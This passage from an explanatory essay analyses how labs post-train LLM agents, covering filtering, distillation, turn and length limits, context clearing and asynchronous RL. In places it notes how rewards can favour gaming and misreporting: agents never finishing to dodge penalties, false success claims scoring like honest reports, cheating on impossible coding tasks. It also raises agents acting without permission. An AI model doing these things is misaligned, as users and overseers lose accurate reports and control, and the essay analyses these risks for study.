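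The loop can also compound the effect of filtering for success. In the earlier example with a judge that accepts 10% of the stops, one round of filtering raised the share of rollouts in which the agent carried on after an error from 50% to 86%. If a new model copies that proportion and its rollouts go through the same filter, the share rises to 97%, and a third round raises it to 99.5%. Zhipu doesn't say how it filters the responses inside the loop or how many rounds it ran, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a small bias could grow.

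Zhipu also favoured long answers. Removing the half of its prompts with the shortest responses improved results on mathematics and science by 2% to 4%, and generating four responses for each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. This filter makes sense for problems where longer responses indicate greater difficulty. For agent tasks, it would discard many requests that need only a single question or a brief refusal in response, but *GLM-4.5* reports the result only for mathematics and science.

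Zhipu trains GLM-4.5 on single function calls during the general RL stage, because the outputs are about as long as those for other tasks and the model learns at a similar speed. For multi-turn tasks, including those with a simulated user, Zhipu trains separate experts and distils them into the main model. As described, the released GLM-4.5 learns from experts that went through RL with a simulated user, but doesn't go through it itself. An expert learns by trial and error which questions help, while the main model learns from the expert's rollouts and may later get into situations that the expert avoided.

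In the last part of post-training, Zhipu targets faults such as mixed languages, repetition and broken formatting, which often occur in less than 1% of outputs. Even at 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight outputs would contain an example to penalise, so Zhipu collects prompts that are likely to trigger the fault. The same approach could work for rare but harmful agent behaviour, such as buying something without permission, though Zhipu doesn't list any such faults.

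### Qwen3's four stages

The Qwen team trains its largest models in four stages. The first is a cold start on long worked solutions. The team keeps this stage short so that RL has room to change the model's reasoning. The second stage is RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the flagship's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

In the third stage, the team uses SFT to combine thinking and direct answers in one model. The model from the second stage generates the thinking examples, which limits how far this SFT can change what it has already learned. The fourth stage is general RL on more than 20 kinds of task, and the report describes agent training as part of this stage.

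The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes scores after each stage, for Qwen3-32B and not for the flagship. In thinking mode, they were:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After combining the modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 (function calls) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house, false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
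| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General RL raised the in-house tool score by 15.1 points but the public BFCL score by only 1.9. The in-house test measures whether the model recognises the user's intent, uses the right format and fills in the parameters correctly. General RL trains several of these skills directly, so the large gain may mostly reflect more reliable tool calls, which a model can achieve without getting much better at planning long tasks.

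The tool score had already risen by 7.1 points in the third stage. The Qwen team says the new examples for that stage included coding, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-play, but doesn't mention tool use. Either the data included tool examples that the team didn't list, or general practice in following instructions also improved tool calls.

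Meanwhile, the scores on hard mathematics and coding fell slightly. The mathematics score dropped by 2.4 points, which is less than one problem out of 30, although the Qwen team averaged 64 attempts at each problem. The LiveCodeBench score also dropped, by 2.7 points. The team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. Since the stages always ran in this order, the table can't show whether training on everything together would have avoided the loss.

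### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Six smaller Qwen3 models skip this process. They first imitate answers written by larger models. After that, the small model, called the student, writes its own answers, and a larger teacher provides the probabilities that it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation, and its usual objective is to minimise

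$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|h_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|h_t)\big)\right],$$

where $h_t$ is all the text before token $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi^*$ is the teacher. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Consider a bug report that leaves open which of two behaviours the program should have. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the agent's decision as one token. The student starts coding with a probability of 80% and asks with a probability of 20%. A teacher that has learned to code without a user asks only 2% of the time. The divergence is

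$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.98} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.02} \approx 0.30,$$

and training reduces it by making the student ask less often. A teacher that asks 70% of the time would push the student the other way. In RL, one score for the whole rollout has to cover this decision along with everything else the agent did. Here, the decision gets its own signal, whether or not the rollout succeeds. Nothing in the formula checks whether the teacher is right.

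The method also differs from ordinary imitation because the student trains on its own rollouts, including its mistakes. If it opens the wrong file, the teacher's probabilities show what to do from there. The teacher's own rollouts might never contain that error.

The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL on Qwen3-8B, starting both from the same version of the model and using only mathematics and coding prompts:

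| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than RL with a tenth of the computation. It also increased the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left this share unchanged. A laboratory that already has a strong teacher therefore has a clear reason to prefer distillation. However, the table's computation figure for distillation doesn't appear to include training the teacher, and someone has to train the first teacher by another method.

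### How DeepSeek replaced mixed RL

DeepSeek has used distillation since V3, which learned much of its reasoning from the R1 reasoning models. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, as well as models for writing and question answering. All started from the same base model and were trained with large-scale RL. They then generated the training data for the final model.

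DeepSeek had examples of long reasoning without tools, and examples of tool use without long reasoning. To combine them, it wrote system prompts instructing the model to call tools while it reasoned. The model did this unreliably, but often enough to produce successful rollouts for RL. V3.2 can run with or without long reasoning, and how much reasoning helps depends on the task. Reasoning raised its score on MCP-Mark from 26.5 to 38.0, but only from 72.1 to 73.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub issues.

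DeepSeek found that a model trained on the specialists' outputs performed slightly worse than the specialists, and that further RL on a mix of reasoning, agent work and alignment with human preferences closed the gap. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, training on them together balanced performance across domains and avoided the forgetting that often occurs when a model trains on one domain after another. DeepSeek doesn't publish a version of V3.2 trained in sequence for comparison, but such forgetting may explain why Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores fell.

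For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but dropped the mixed RL stage and used on-policy distillation in its place. With several teachers, the objective is a weighted sum, in which each type of prompt has its own teacher:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|h_t)\,\|\,\pi_i^*(\cdot|h_t)\big)\right].$$

Here, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a set of prompts, $\pi_i^*$ is the teacher for that set, and $\alpha_i$ is the set's share of the training. DeepSeek trained the specialists described in *DeepSeek-V4* for different subjects, with separate ones for each of the model's three levels of reasoning effort.

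Distillation has several advantages that could explain the change. In mixed RL, the final model has to learn each task by trial and error, even though a specialist has already learned it. The Qwen experiment suggests that copying the specialist's probabilities takes much less compute. Distillation also uses the same kind of signal in every domain, so DeepSeek no longer has to balance test results against a judge's scores in one run. And if one specialist turns out badly, DeepSeek can retrain it without changing the others. DeepSeek still has to decide which skills matter most when it sets the weights $\alpha_i$.

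### What a merged model loses

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested how well this kind of merging works outside the training tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B with RL on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled these specialists back into the original model, singly and in combination. On benchmarks close to the training data, students of a single specialist reached about 97% of their teachers' scores. On three sets of harder competition problems, every method left the model worse than before:

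| Training | Average loss on the harder benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|
| RL on one set of problems | 11.43 |
| On-policy distillation from one specialist | 8.56 |
| Mixed RL on two or three sets | 15.73 |
| On-policy distillation from two or three specialists | 11.18 |

Distillation therefore caused less forgetting than mixed RL, which supports DeepSeek's choice. But the specialists' forgetting partly results from how Wang and colleagues classified the benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as outside the training tasks if at least one specialist scored no more than 97% of the original model's result, so every benchmark in that group was certain to show a loss for at least one specialist. This affects the comparison between mixed RL and distillation from several teachers less, because they didn't use either of those models' scores to group the benchmarks.

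The student still lost 2.96 points on the harder problems when the team used a better teacher, Qwen3-32B, which was stronger than the student on those problems too. The student had practised only on narrow sets of prompts, so the teacher could correct it only on those. In further experiments, combining a better teacher with broader data eliminated the drop. Mixing in training that preserves the original model's behaviour also helped on five of eight benchmarks. Moonshot's auxiliary loss has a similar purpose, so this result indirectly supports it.

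For agents, it matters more whether separately learned skills work together. Wang and colleagues merged a coding teacher with an agent teacher and tested the result on repairing real software, which requires both skills. They did the same for long documents and mathematics, and for long documents and code. The merged models improved on the separate skills, but on the combined tasks they scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. The model that combined code and long documents improved on all three tests of the separate skills but was no better than the original model at answering questions about long code.

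This matters for any laboratory that trains coding and conversation separately, because its model may code well and talk sensibly to customers but fail to stop in the middle of a coding task and ask what the user wants. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and none of the combined tasks involved a user, so they establish the general risk but not how large it is in DeepSeek-V4.

### Do habits from unattended work carry over?

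The published evidence on skill transfer is mixed. Zhipu claims that RL on search and software tasks improved general tool use, but it gives no figures, and DeepSeek's results on τ²-Bench and two other benchmarks conflict with the claim. Lyu and colleagues' result falls between the two. Training on mathematics and search helped Qwen3-8B much more on telecom tasks than on retail tasks. On retail tasks, the large gain came only with incomplete requests and a simulated user.

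Together, these results suggest that practice in search and coding can teach a weak model to use tools in general, but teaches it much less about dealing with a customer. Zhipu and DeepSeek may both be right, since they started with models that had different abilities and measured different things.

None of these scores measures a habit such as asking before acting. An agent can complete more of τ²-Bench by calling the tools correctly while asking as often as before, and it could score higher while asking less if its guesses improved.

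Habits learned in one domain may carry over to others because all the domains share one set of parameters. V3.2's agent training consists mostly of coding and search tasks, where asking the user a question usually earns no reward. DeepSeek also observed that V3.2 often checks its work redundantly, which makes its rollouts so long that they overflow the context on some tool benchmarks. The model may have learned to keep checking from being rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and coding, although DeepSeek doesn't attribute the habit to any particular training.

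However, a model can learn to behave differently in different settings if something in the text tells it which setting it is in. Qwen3, for example, has a thinking and a non-thinking mode. The Qwen team inserted instructions to think or not to think at random points in a conversation, and after general RL, Qwen3-32B scored 98.9 on a test of whether it followed them, up from 88.7. In the same way, a model might learn to ask questions when talking to a customer and to carry on alone when repairing code. This is harder when a developer is at the keyboard while the agent repairs code, because the repository, the bug report and the tools all look like the unattended training tasks. The agent may well behave as if nobody were there.

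DeepSeek designed V3.2 to keep its earlier reasoning while it reads tool results, because repeating the reasoning after every tool call wasted tokens. When a new user message arrives, the system discards that reasoning and leaves only the tool calls and their results. An agent that stops to ask which flight the traveller prefers therefore has to reconstruct its reasoning after the answer, while one that guesses keeps it. Whether this affects behaviour depends on how often V3.2 received user replies during RL, and DeepSeek doesn't describe a simulated user there.

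To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise on unattended coding and search tasks, then count how often each asks a clarifying question when given the same incomplete requests. They would need to include requests that resemble customer service and requests that resemble software work, and count the two kinds separately, because an average could hide a habit that appears in only one.

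## Length limits, truncation and turn budgets

An agent that keeps working during training eventually reaches a limit on the tokens it can write, the turns it can take, or the text it can read at once (its context window). The lab then has to decide how to score the unfinished rollout. That decision affects whether the agent learns to work longer, to hurry, or to submit something before it reaches the limit.

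### Tokens, turns and context

An output limit caps the tokens the model writes, and a turn budget caps the exchanges or tool calls in a rollout. The context window caps everything the model can read at once, including the request, its own earlier text and the tool results. Suppose a coding agent writes 300 tokens per call and gets 1,500 back. It fills a 128,000-token window after 71 calls, although it has written only about 21,000 tokens itself. If each result were 300 tokens, the window would last 213 calls, and a cap of 100 turns would end the rollout first.

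Asking a traveller which flight to take uses as much of a turn budget as reading a long file, but the question and reply together might use only 60 tokens of a token limit. Asking can also save turns. If an agent guesses wrong half the time and needs 20 extra turns to notice and undo the mistake, guessing uses 10 extra turns on average, while asking uses one. A tight limit therefore favours asking when a simulated user answers, but in unattended tasks the question only uses up a turn.

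A limit in evaluation can only lower the score of a finished model, whereas a limit in training changes the model. The laboratories disclose much more about evaluation:

| Model | Limit on length in RL | Turn budget in agent RL | Limits in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | token budget per type of task, no figures | not stated | 8,192 output tokens, or 16,384 in one SWE-bench setting; 128K context |
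| GLM-4.5 | 64K output tokens in reasoning RL; not stated for agent RL | not stated | 100 iterations on SWE-bench Verified; 128K context |
| Qwen3 | not stated | not stated | 32,768 output tokens, or 38,912 on AIME; optional thinking budget |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | length penalty, no figures | not stated | 128K context, with old material removed in some search tests |

None of the four laboratories reports the maximum number of turns in agent RL, which would best show how long an agent could keep working on a task during training. Zhipu's cap of 100 iterations applies to a test of the finished model, so it isn't evidence of the cap in training.

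The closest thing to a turn budget in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is a limit of 20 code executions, stated in a system prompt that DeepSeek used to get the model started on calling tools while reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't say whether any software enforced the limit, but the model could plan for it because it was in the prompt. Moonshot doesn't say whether K2 was given its token budgets. If it wasn't, it could only learn a typical length for each kind of task.

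Qwen3's thinking budget works differently, because the user sets it after training. When the model's reasoning reaches the chosen length, the software interrupts it and inserts a message that the user's time is limited and the model must answer from its thinking so far. The model then answers. The Qwen team didn't train Qwen3 to do this, and attributes the ability to training it both with long reasoning and with none. The budget doesn't cover tool calls, but a similar message could warn an agent that it is on its last turn, so that it could report what it had done instead of stopping mid-edit.

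### Scoring a rollout that ran out of room

RL tends to make a model's answers longer. Moonshot argues in *Kimi K2* that the extra tokens can help with complex reasoning but often don't justify the added compute on other tasks. It therefore truncates and penalizes any response that exceeds the token budget for its type of task. Moonshot reports a significant gain in token efficiency, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whether tool results count towards the budget. If they do, an agent that reads a long file while fixing a bug has fewer tokens left for the fix.

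The table compares a penalty with the alternatives for eight hypothetical rollouts on one task. Three succeed, three finish with a wrong result and two reach the limit. Successes get a reward of 1 and wrong results get 0. The penalty of 0.5 in the last row is an invented figure.

| Treatment of the two cut-off rollouts | Mean reward | Score of a success | Score of a wrong result | Score of a cut-off rollout |
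|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Excluded | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | none |
| Reward of −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Giving the two cut-off rollouts a reward of 0 makes the model less likely to repeat anything in them, including a sensible investigation that needed ten more turns. This discourages long attempts in general.

If the two rollouts are excluded, the model learns nothing from them, so training no longer pushes it to finish in time. An agent that makes no progress until it hits the limit gets no penalty, while one that submits a wrong result scores −0.5. An agent that can't solve a task therefore does better by never finishing.

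The penalty has the opposite effect, because a wrong result now scores 0.5 higher than an unfinished attempt and the agent gains by submitting something before the limit. The submission could be an honest report that the work is incomplete. But if the check gives every unsuccessful ending a reward of 0, a false claim of success scores just as high. The rest of the reward must therefore train the agent to make its final message accurate.

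The treatment of cut-off rollouts can also decide which way of working the model learns. Suppose a thorough method reaches the limit in 40% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of those it finishes, while a quick method always finishes and succeeds 55% of the time. If cut-off rollouts get 0, the thorough method has an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and training favours the quick one. With the penalty of 0.5, the thorough method's average drops to 0.28. If the laboratory excludes cut-off rollouts, that average is 0.8, and training favours the thorough method. A higher limit could also reverse the result. Even if cut-off rollouts get 0, the thorough method has the higher average once fewer than about 31% of its attempts reach the limit.

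Excluding truncated samples has a different effect in imitation learning. Zhipu removes them when it collects its experts' answers for SFT. If half of the attempts used the thorough method and half the quick one, the thorough method would make up 37.5% of the examples remaining after this removal, before any check for correctness. The new model would copy that proportion and become quicker, even though no reward had favoured speed.

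### Long failures and the average over tokens

Length also matters when training spreads a rollout's score over its tokens. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* has the form

$$\frac{m_1 + \cdots + m_K}{K}, \qquad m_i = \frac{u_{i,1} + \cdots + u_{i,L_i}}{L_i},$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the term for its token $t$. Because the formula averages within each rollout first, a token in a failed rollout of 100,000 tokens gets a tenth of the push that it would get in an equally bad rollout of 10,000. Training therefore discourages the individual steps of long failures less, and it reinforces the steps of short successes more. DeepSeek's length penalty works against the part of this that favours slow failure.

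For code RL, Zhipu compared this kind of average with one that gives every token in the batch the same weight. According to *GLM-4.5*, the equal weighting made training converge faster, reduced the length bias, and suppressed overly simple or repetitive samples. The experiment used a smaller model, as did Zhipu's other comparisons of this kind. Moonshot's formula for Kimi K2.5 also divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. With this weighting, a failure of 100,000 tokens affects the model about ten times as much as one of 10,000. Long failures are therefore no longer penalized too lightly, but long rollouts can dominate a batch.

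### Short limits can leave lasting habits

Earlier research had suggested starting RL with a short maximum output length and raising it in stages. Zhipu compared this with using a 64K-token limit from the start and found that raising the limit in stages did worse.

According to Zhipu, SFT had already taught the model to write answers of up to 64K tokens. Under the shorter limits, its average output length fell and it lost part of this ability. The final stage at 64K didn't restore the lost performance, and Zhipu calls the drop irreversible. The evidence is two training curves from a smaller experimental model on reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show how a growing turn budget would affect an agent. The result may also depend on the model already being able to write long answers when this training starts.

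Moonshot later found a related problem with budgets like K2's. In *Kimi K2.5*, it reports that models trained under rigid budgets often fail to use extra tokens when they get them, and cut their reasoning short on complex problems. It calls this length-overfitting. Its remedy, Toggle, switches between two phases every few training iterations. In one phase the model can write up to the maximum length and gets its ordinary reward $r$. In the other, the reward for an answer $y$ is

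$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \bar r < \lambda \text{ or } |y| \le b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, $\lambda$ is a threshold and $b$ is the budget for that problem. Moonshot sets $b$ at the start of training, at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers.

Suppose the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.5 and six of eight answers are correct, one of them over the budget. The mean reward is 0.75, so the budget applies and the long correct answer gets 0. This lowers the mean to 0.625, so the long answer scores −0.625 instead of the +0.25 it would have scored in the other phase. If only two of eight answers to a harder problem are correct, the mean is 0.25, which is below the threshold. The budget then doesn't apply, and both correct answers score +0.75 whatever their length.

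Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length. Its output became 25% to 30% shorter on average with a negligible effect on performance, and it repeated checks much less often. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, answers to general science and knowledge questions also became shorter, which is further evidence that training for shorter answers in one domain shortens them in others. However, Toggle only takes reward away from correct answers. Wrong answers get 0 at any length, so it doesn't teach an agent to give up sooner on a task it can't solve.

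DeepSeek accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for shorter answers. It says that a length constraint held back V3.2's scores, and it trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker length penalty. On the February 2025 round of the HMMT mathematics competition, V3.2 scored 92.5 with an average of 19,000 output tokens, and Speciale scored 99.2 with 27,000. In competitive programming, V3.2 reached a Codeforces rating of 2386 with 42,000 tokens, and Speciale reached 2701 with 77,000. DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs, so the weaker penalty wasn't the only difference between the models. The models used no tools in either test.

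### More turns at test time

For an agent, a larger budget mostly means more turns. Zhipu varied the number of turns on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with more turns. Zhipu plots the curve but gives no values in the text. It compares the effect to a reasoning model's gains from thinking longer, except that an agent uses the extra computation to search again, or to write tests and correct its own code.

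Every BrowseComp question has an answer somewhere on the web, so another search always has some chance of finding it. The result is therefore good evidence for generous turn budgets in search, but weaker evidence for them when a booking system has refused a change, because repeated attempts will probably keep failing. In the coding tests by Zhong and colleagues, extra attempts raised cheating on impossible tasks slightly more than they raised success on solvable ones.

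### Working past the context window

More turns eventually fill the window. On BrowseComp, roughly 20% or more of the questions took V3.2 beyond its 128K tokens. DeepSeek therefore tested ways of clearing space once a rollout has used 80% of the window, or about 102,000 tokens:

| Strategy | What remains of the earlier work | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| No management | everything, until the window is full | 51.4 |
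| Summary | a summary, with which the rollout starts again | 60.2 |
| Discard-75% | the most recent quarter of the tool calls | chart only |
| Discard-all | no tool calls | 67.6 |

With summaries, the average rollout grew to 364 steps, which DeepSeek considers inefficient for the improvement gained. Discard-all, which deletes everything, was simpler and worked better. DeepSeek also ran several independent attempts at each question and kept the one with the fewest steps. This approach was about as accurate as Discard-all but needed many more steps.

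The gain of 16.2 points is surprisingly large. If exactly 20% of the questions had overflowed the context window, and managing the context had helped only those, the agent would have answered about 81% of them correctly. Without context management, it answered at most 64% of the remaining questions correctly. So either well over 20% of the questions overflowed, or clearing the window early also helped some rollouts that would have fitted. A fresh start may help because the agent no longer rereads its unsuccessful leads, whereas a summary can carry a wrong idea forward. DeepSeek doesn't test this explanation.

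Forgetting does little harm in search, because repeating a search changes nothing. But an agent that books flights could lose its record of a payment and pay again. Before clearing its context window, it would need to save a list of completed actions and anything the traveller had allowed or ruled out.

A larger window postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. Moonshot evaluated Kimi K2.5 with a window of 256K tokens, twice the size of V3.2's, and Discard-all still raised its BrowseComp score from 60.6 to 74.9. DeepSeek designed V4 for contexts of up to a million tokens. Rollouts of that length are slow to generate, and one way to handle this is to pause them and resume them later.

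DeepSeek describes its strategies as a way to extend the token budget at test time. Using them in RL too, which is known as training with context compaction, would change what the model learns. A rollout with two resets consists of three separate stretches of text, which share one final reward. That reward would also apply to the summaries, because the model writes them itself. If a summary left out the traveller's price limit and the booking then failed, training would make that summary less likely. DeepSeek would also have to decide again how to weight length. If each stretch counted as a separate rollout in the average, an attempt with two resets would have three times the influence of one with none.

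### Counting steps when agents work in parallel

A turn budget becomes ambiguous when one agent can start others. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator hands parts of a task to subagents that work at the same time, and Moonshot limits the resulting rollout by what it calls critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of stages, $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps subagent $i$ takes in that stage. Among the subagents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps counts.

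Suppose the orchestrator starts three subagents that take 10, 12 and 20 steps, and then writes the answer. The rollout contains 44 steps, but only (1 + 20) + 1 = 22 are critical. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 14 steps and the number of critical steps falls to 16. Adding a fourth subagent with 15 steps to the uneven version would not change its critical count. The measure therefore limits how long the user waits, not how much computation the agents use or how many actions they take.

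Moonshot constrains both training and evaluation in this way but does not report the maximum. It also writes training tasks that a single agent would find difficult to complete within fixed budgets for reasoning steps and tool calls. The orchestrator can finish these tasks in time by dividing the work among subagents, so the limits train it to do so. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many pieces of information, the subagents raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% and made the search up to 4.5 times faster.

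### Starting a rollout partway through

Long tasks are hard to learn even when the limit is generous, because every attempt may fail before the end. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a method that shortens the remaining task instead of raising the limit. When all the rollouts in a group fail, training resumes from partway through a known successful rollout. The team moves the starting point later if the task is still too difficult, and earlier as the model improves.

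Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to recover from an error. It completes the task in 1.5% of its attempts, and only 11% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. If it starts with the first 30 steps already done, it succeeds 35% of the time, and 97% of groups contain a success.

The team trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion total parameters and raised its pass rate on the hard part of the team's own benchmark from 9.16% to 37.11%. That gain comes from the whole programme, including new environments and SFT, so it doesn't measure the effect of this method alone.

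The starting point also determines which decisions the agent practises. An agent usually needs to ask about an incomplete request near the beginning. In a rollout that resumes after step 30, the traveller's choice of flight was already settled in the borrowed opening, so the agent practises only completing the task. It can practise asking once the opening has become short enough to leave that choice undecided, if the task includes a user who can answer.

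## Running long rollouts without idle hardware

Generous limits let some rollouts run far longer than others. One coding agent fixes its bug in five minutes, while another spends an hour reinstalling packages and rerunning tests. Suppose a laboratory runs 64 rollouts in parallel, of which 60 take 5 minutes and 4 take 60 minutes, and starts training only when all have finished. The 64 slots are available for a total of 64 × 60 = 3,840 minutes, but the rollouts use only 60 × 5 + 4 × 60 = 540 minutes, or about 14%.

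If each slot started a new rollout as soon as it became free, the same hardware would complete about 455 rollouts an hour. The slow ones would still be only 6% of the total but would take 44% of the working time (240 of every 540 minutes). A laboratory could save that time by dropping them, but would lose the attempts in which the agent persisted longest. Scheduling therefore affects what the model learns, even though the reports treat it as infrastructure.

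### Kimi K2 pauses unfinished rollouts

Synchronous RL alternates between generating rollouts and updating the model. Moonshot trains Kimi K2 this way, with both steps on the same machines. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, generates a batch of rollouts. The training engine then updates the parameters and sends them to the inference engine for the next batch. Each engine frees GPU memory while the other runs.

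Moving a trillion parameters from the training engine to the inference engine is difficult because the two engines divide them among the GPUs differently. According to *Kimi K2*, doing this quickly through a network file system would require a total bandwidth of several petabytes per second. Moonshot instead built a checkpoint engine that broadcasts all the parameters to every machine, and each part of the inference engine takes what it needs. This transfers several times more data than sending each machine only its own part, but it requires less coordination between machines, and Moonshot found it faster. A full update takes less than 30 seconds.

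Moonshot pauses slow rollouts and resumes them in the next iteration, a technique known as partial rollouts. If each iteration allows five minutes for generation, a 60-minute rollout takes 12 iterations. The rollout stays in the data, but 12 successive versions of the model each write part of it, so its opening comes from a version 11 updates older than the one that finishes it.

Group-relative scoring complicates this, because a rollout's score depends on the other attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of being slow, regardless of the task, about 40% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt (1 − (15/16)⁸). Moonshot could hold back the whole group until the last attempt finishes, which makes the other seven older too, or score the finished attempts first, which leaves the slow one out of the mean. Moonshot doesn't say in its report which it does.

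GPUs also sit idle while an agent waits for its tools. If an agent spends 10 seconds of each turn writing and 30 seconds waiting for test results, only a quarter of the rollouts need the GPUs at any moment, so it takes four times as many rollouts to keep them busy. This helps explain why Moonshot built its system to run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. Moonshot also runs heavy environments as separate services, which are easier to expand.

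### GLM-4.5 generates and trains at the same time

Slime, Zhipu's open-source RL framework, can run synchronously or asynchronously. For reasoning and general tasks, generation and training share the same machines, as they do for K2. For agent tasks such as software engineering, Zhipu divides the GPUs into two groups. One group generates rollouts continuously, so a slow rollout holds up only its own slot. The other trains the model and periodically sends the first group new parameters.

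The split of GPUs between generation and training has to suit the workload. Suppose a batch takes 800 GPU-minutes to generate and 200 to train on. If 80 of 100 GPUs generate and 20 train, both steps take ten minutes and no GPU waits. With a 50/50 split, generation takes 16 minutes and training takes 4, so the training GPUs are idle three quarters of the time. The best split also changes if agents learn to work longer during RL, as Qwen3-Coder-Next did.

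Slime has a common interface for existing agent programs, which call GLM-4.5 over HTTP as they would any online model. It stores the rollouts as lists of messages in a central data pool, from which the training GPUs draw. Zhipu can therefore train GLM-4.5 inside the programs that people will later use it with, without building each program into the training system. The pool supports separate filters for each type of task, but *GLM-4.5* doesn't say whether any filter removes rollouts because of their age or duration.

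Zhipu stores the model's parameters as 8-bit numbers during rollouts to speed up generation, and as 16-bit numbers during training. The model that generates a rollout therefore differs slightly from the one being trained, even before the first update.

### Correcting for older versions

RL formulas assume that the rollouts show how the current model behaves. Suppose an older version asked a clarifying question in 20 of 100 rollouts and acted immediately in the other 80. Training has since raised the probability of asking to 40%. Without a correction, these rollouts make questions look half as common as they now are. The usual correction is to multiply each token's contribution by the probability ratio

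$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|h_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t|h_t)},$$

where $y_t$ is the token, $h_t$ is the text before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the version that generated the token. If we treat the decision as one token, the ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for asking and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for acting. The 20 questions then count as 40 and the 80 immediate actions as 60, which matches the current model.

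The ratio drifts away from 1 as the model changes. If each of 11 updates raises the probability of asking by 5%, the ratio reaches 1.05¹¹, or about 1.71. The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 22,000, so a single rollout could outweigh thousands of others. One remedy is to apply the ratio token by token and limit its effect.

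GRPO, which DeepSeek used for V3.2, does this by clipping. Leaving aside a separate penalty, each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the rollout's group-relative score and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. If a token from a successful rollout has a ratio of 1.5, the formula uses 1.2. Making the token even more likely no longer improves the result, so training stops pushing its probability up. If the ratio is 0.5, the formula uses 0.5 and training still pushes the probability up.

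For a failed rollout, training stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen below 80% of its old value. If the token has become more likely, training continues to lower its probability, however large the increase.

### How DeepSeek stabilised V3.2

Rollouts can be out of date even if they all finish within a single iteration. DeepSeek generates a large batch, splits it into smaller ones and updates the model after each. With eight small batches, the last one trains a model seven updates newer than the one that generated it. Generation and training software can also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text.

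*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes several remedies. One is to exclude a rollout from the reward part of the formula if it scored below its group's mean and the model has moved too far away from it:

$$A < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t|h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t|h_t)} > \delta.$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is a threshold whose value DeepSeek doesn't give. An average of 0.05 means the current model typically gives each token about 95% of its old probability. Because the formula averages over tokens, it doesn't exclude a rollout simply for being long. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would now be unlikely to make can mislead it. DeepSeek reports that the rule stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs.

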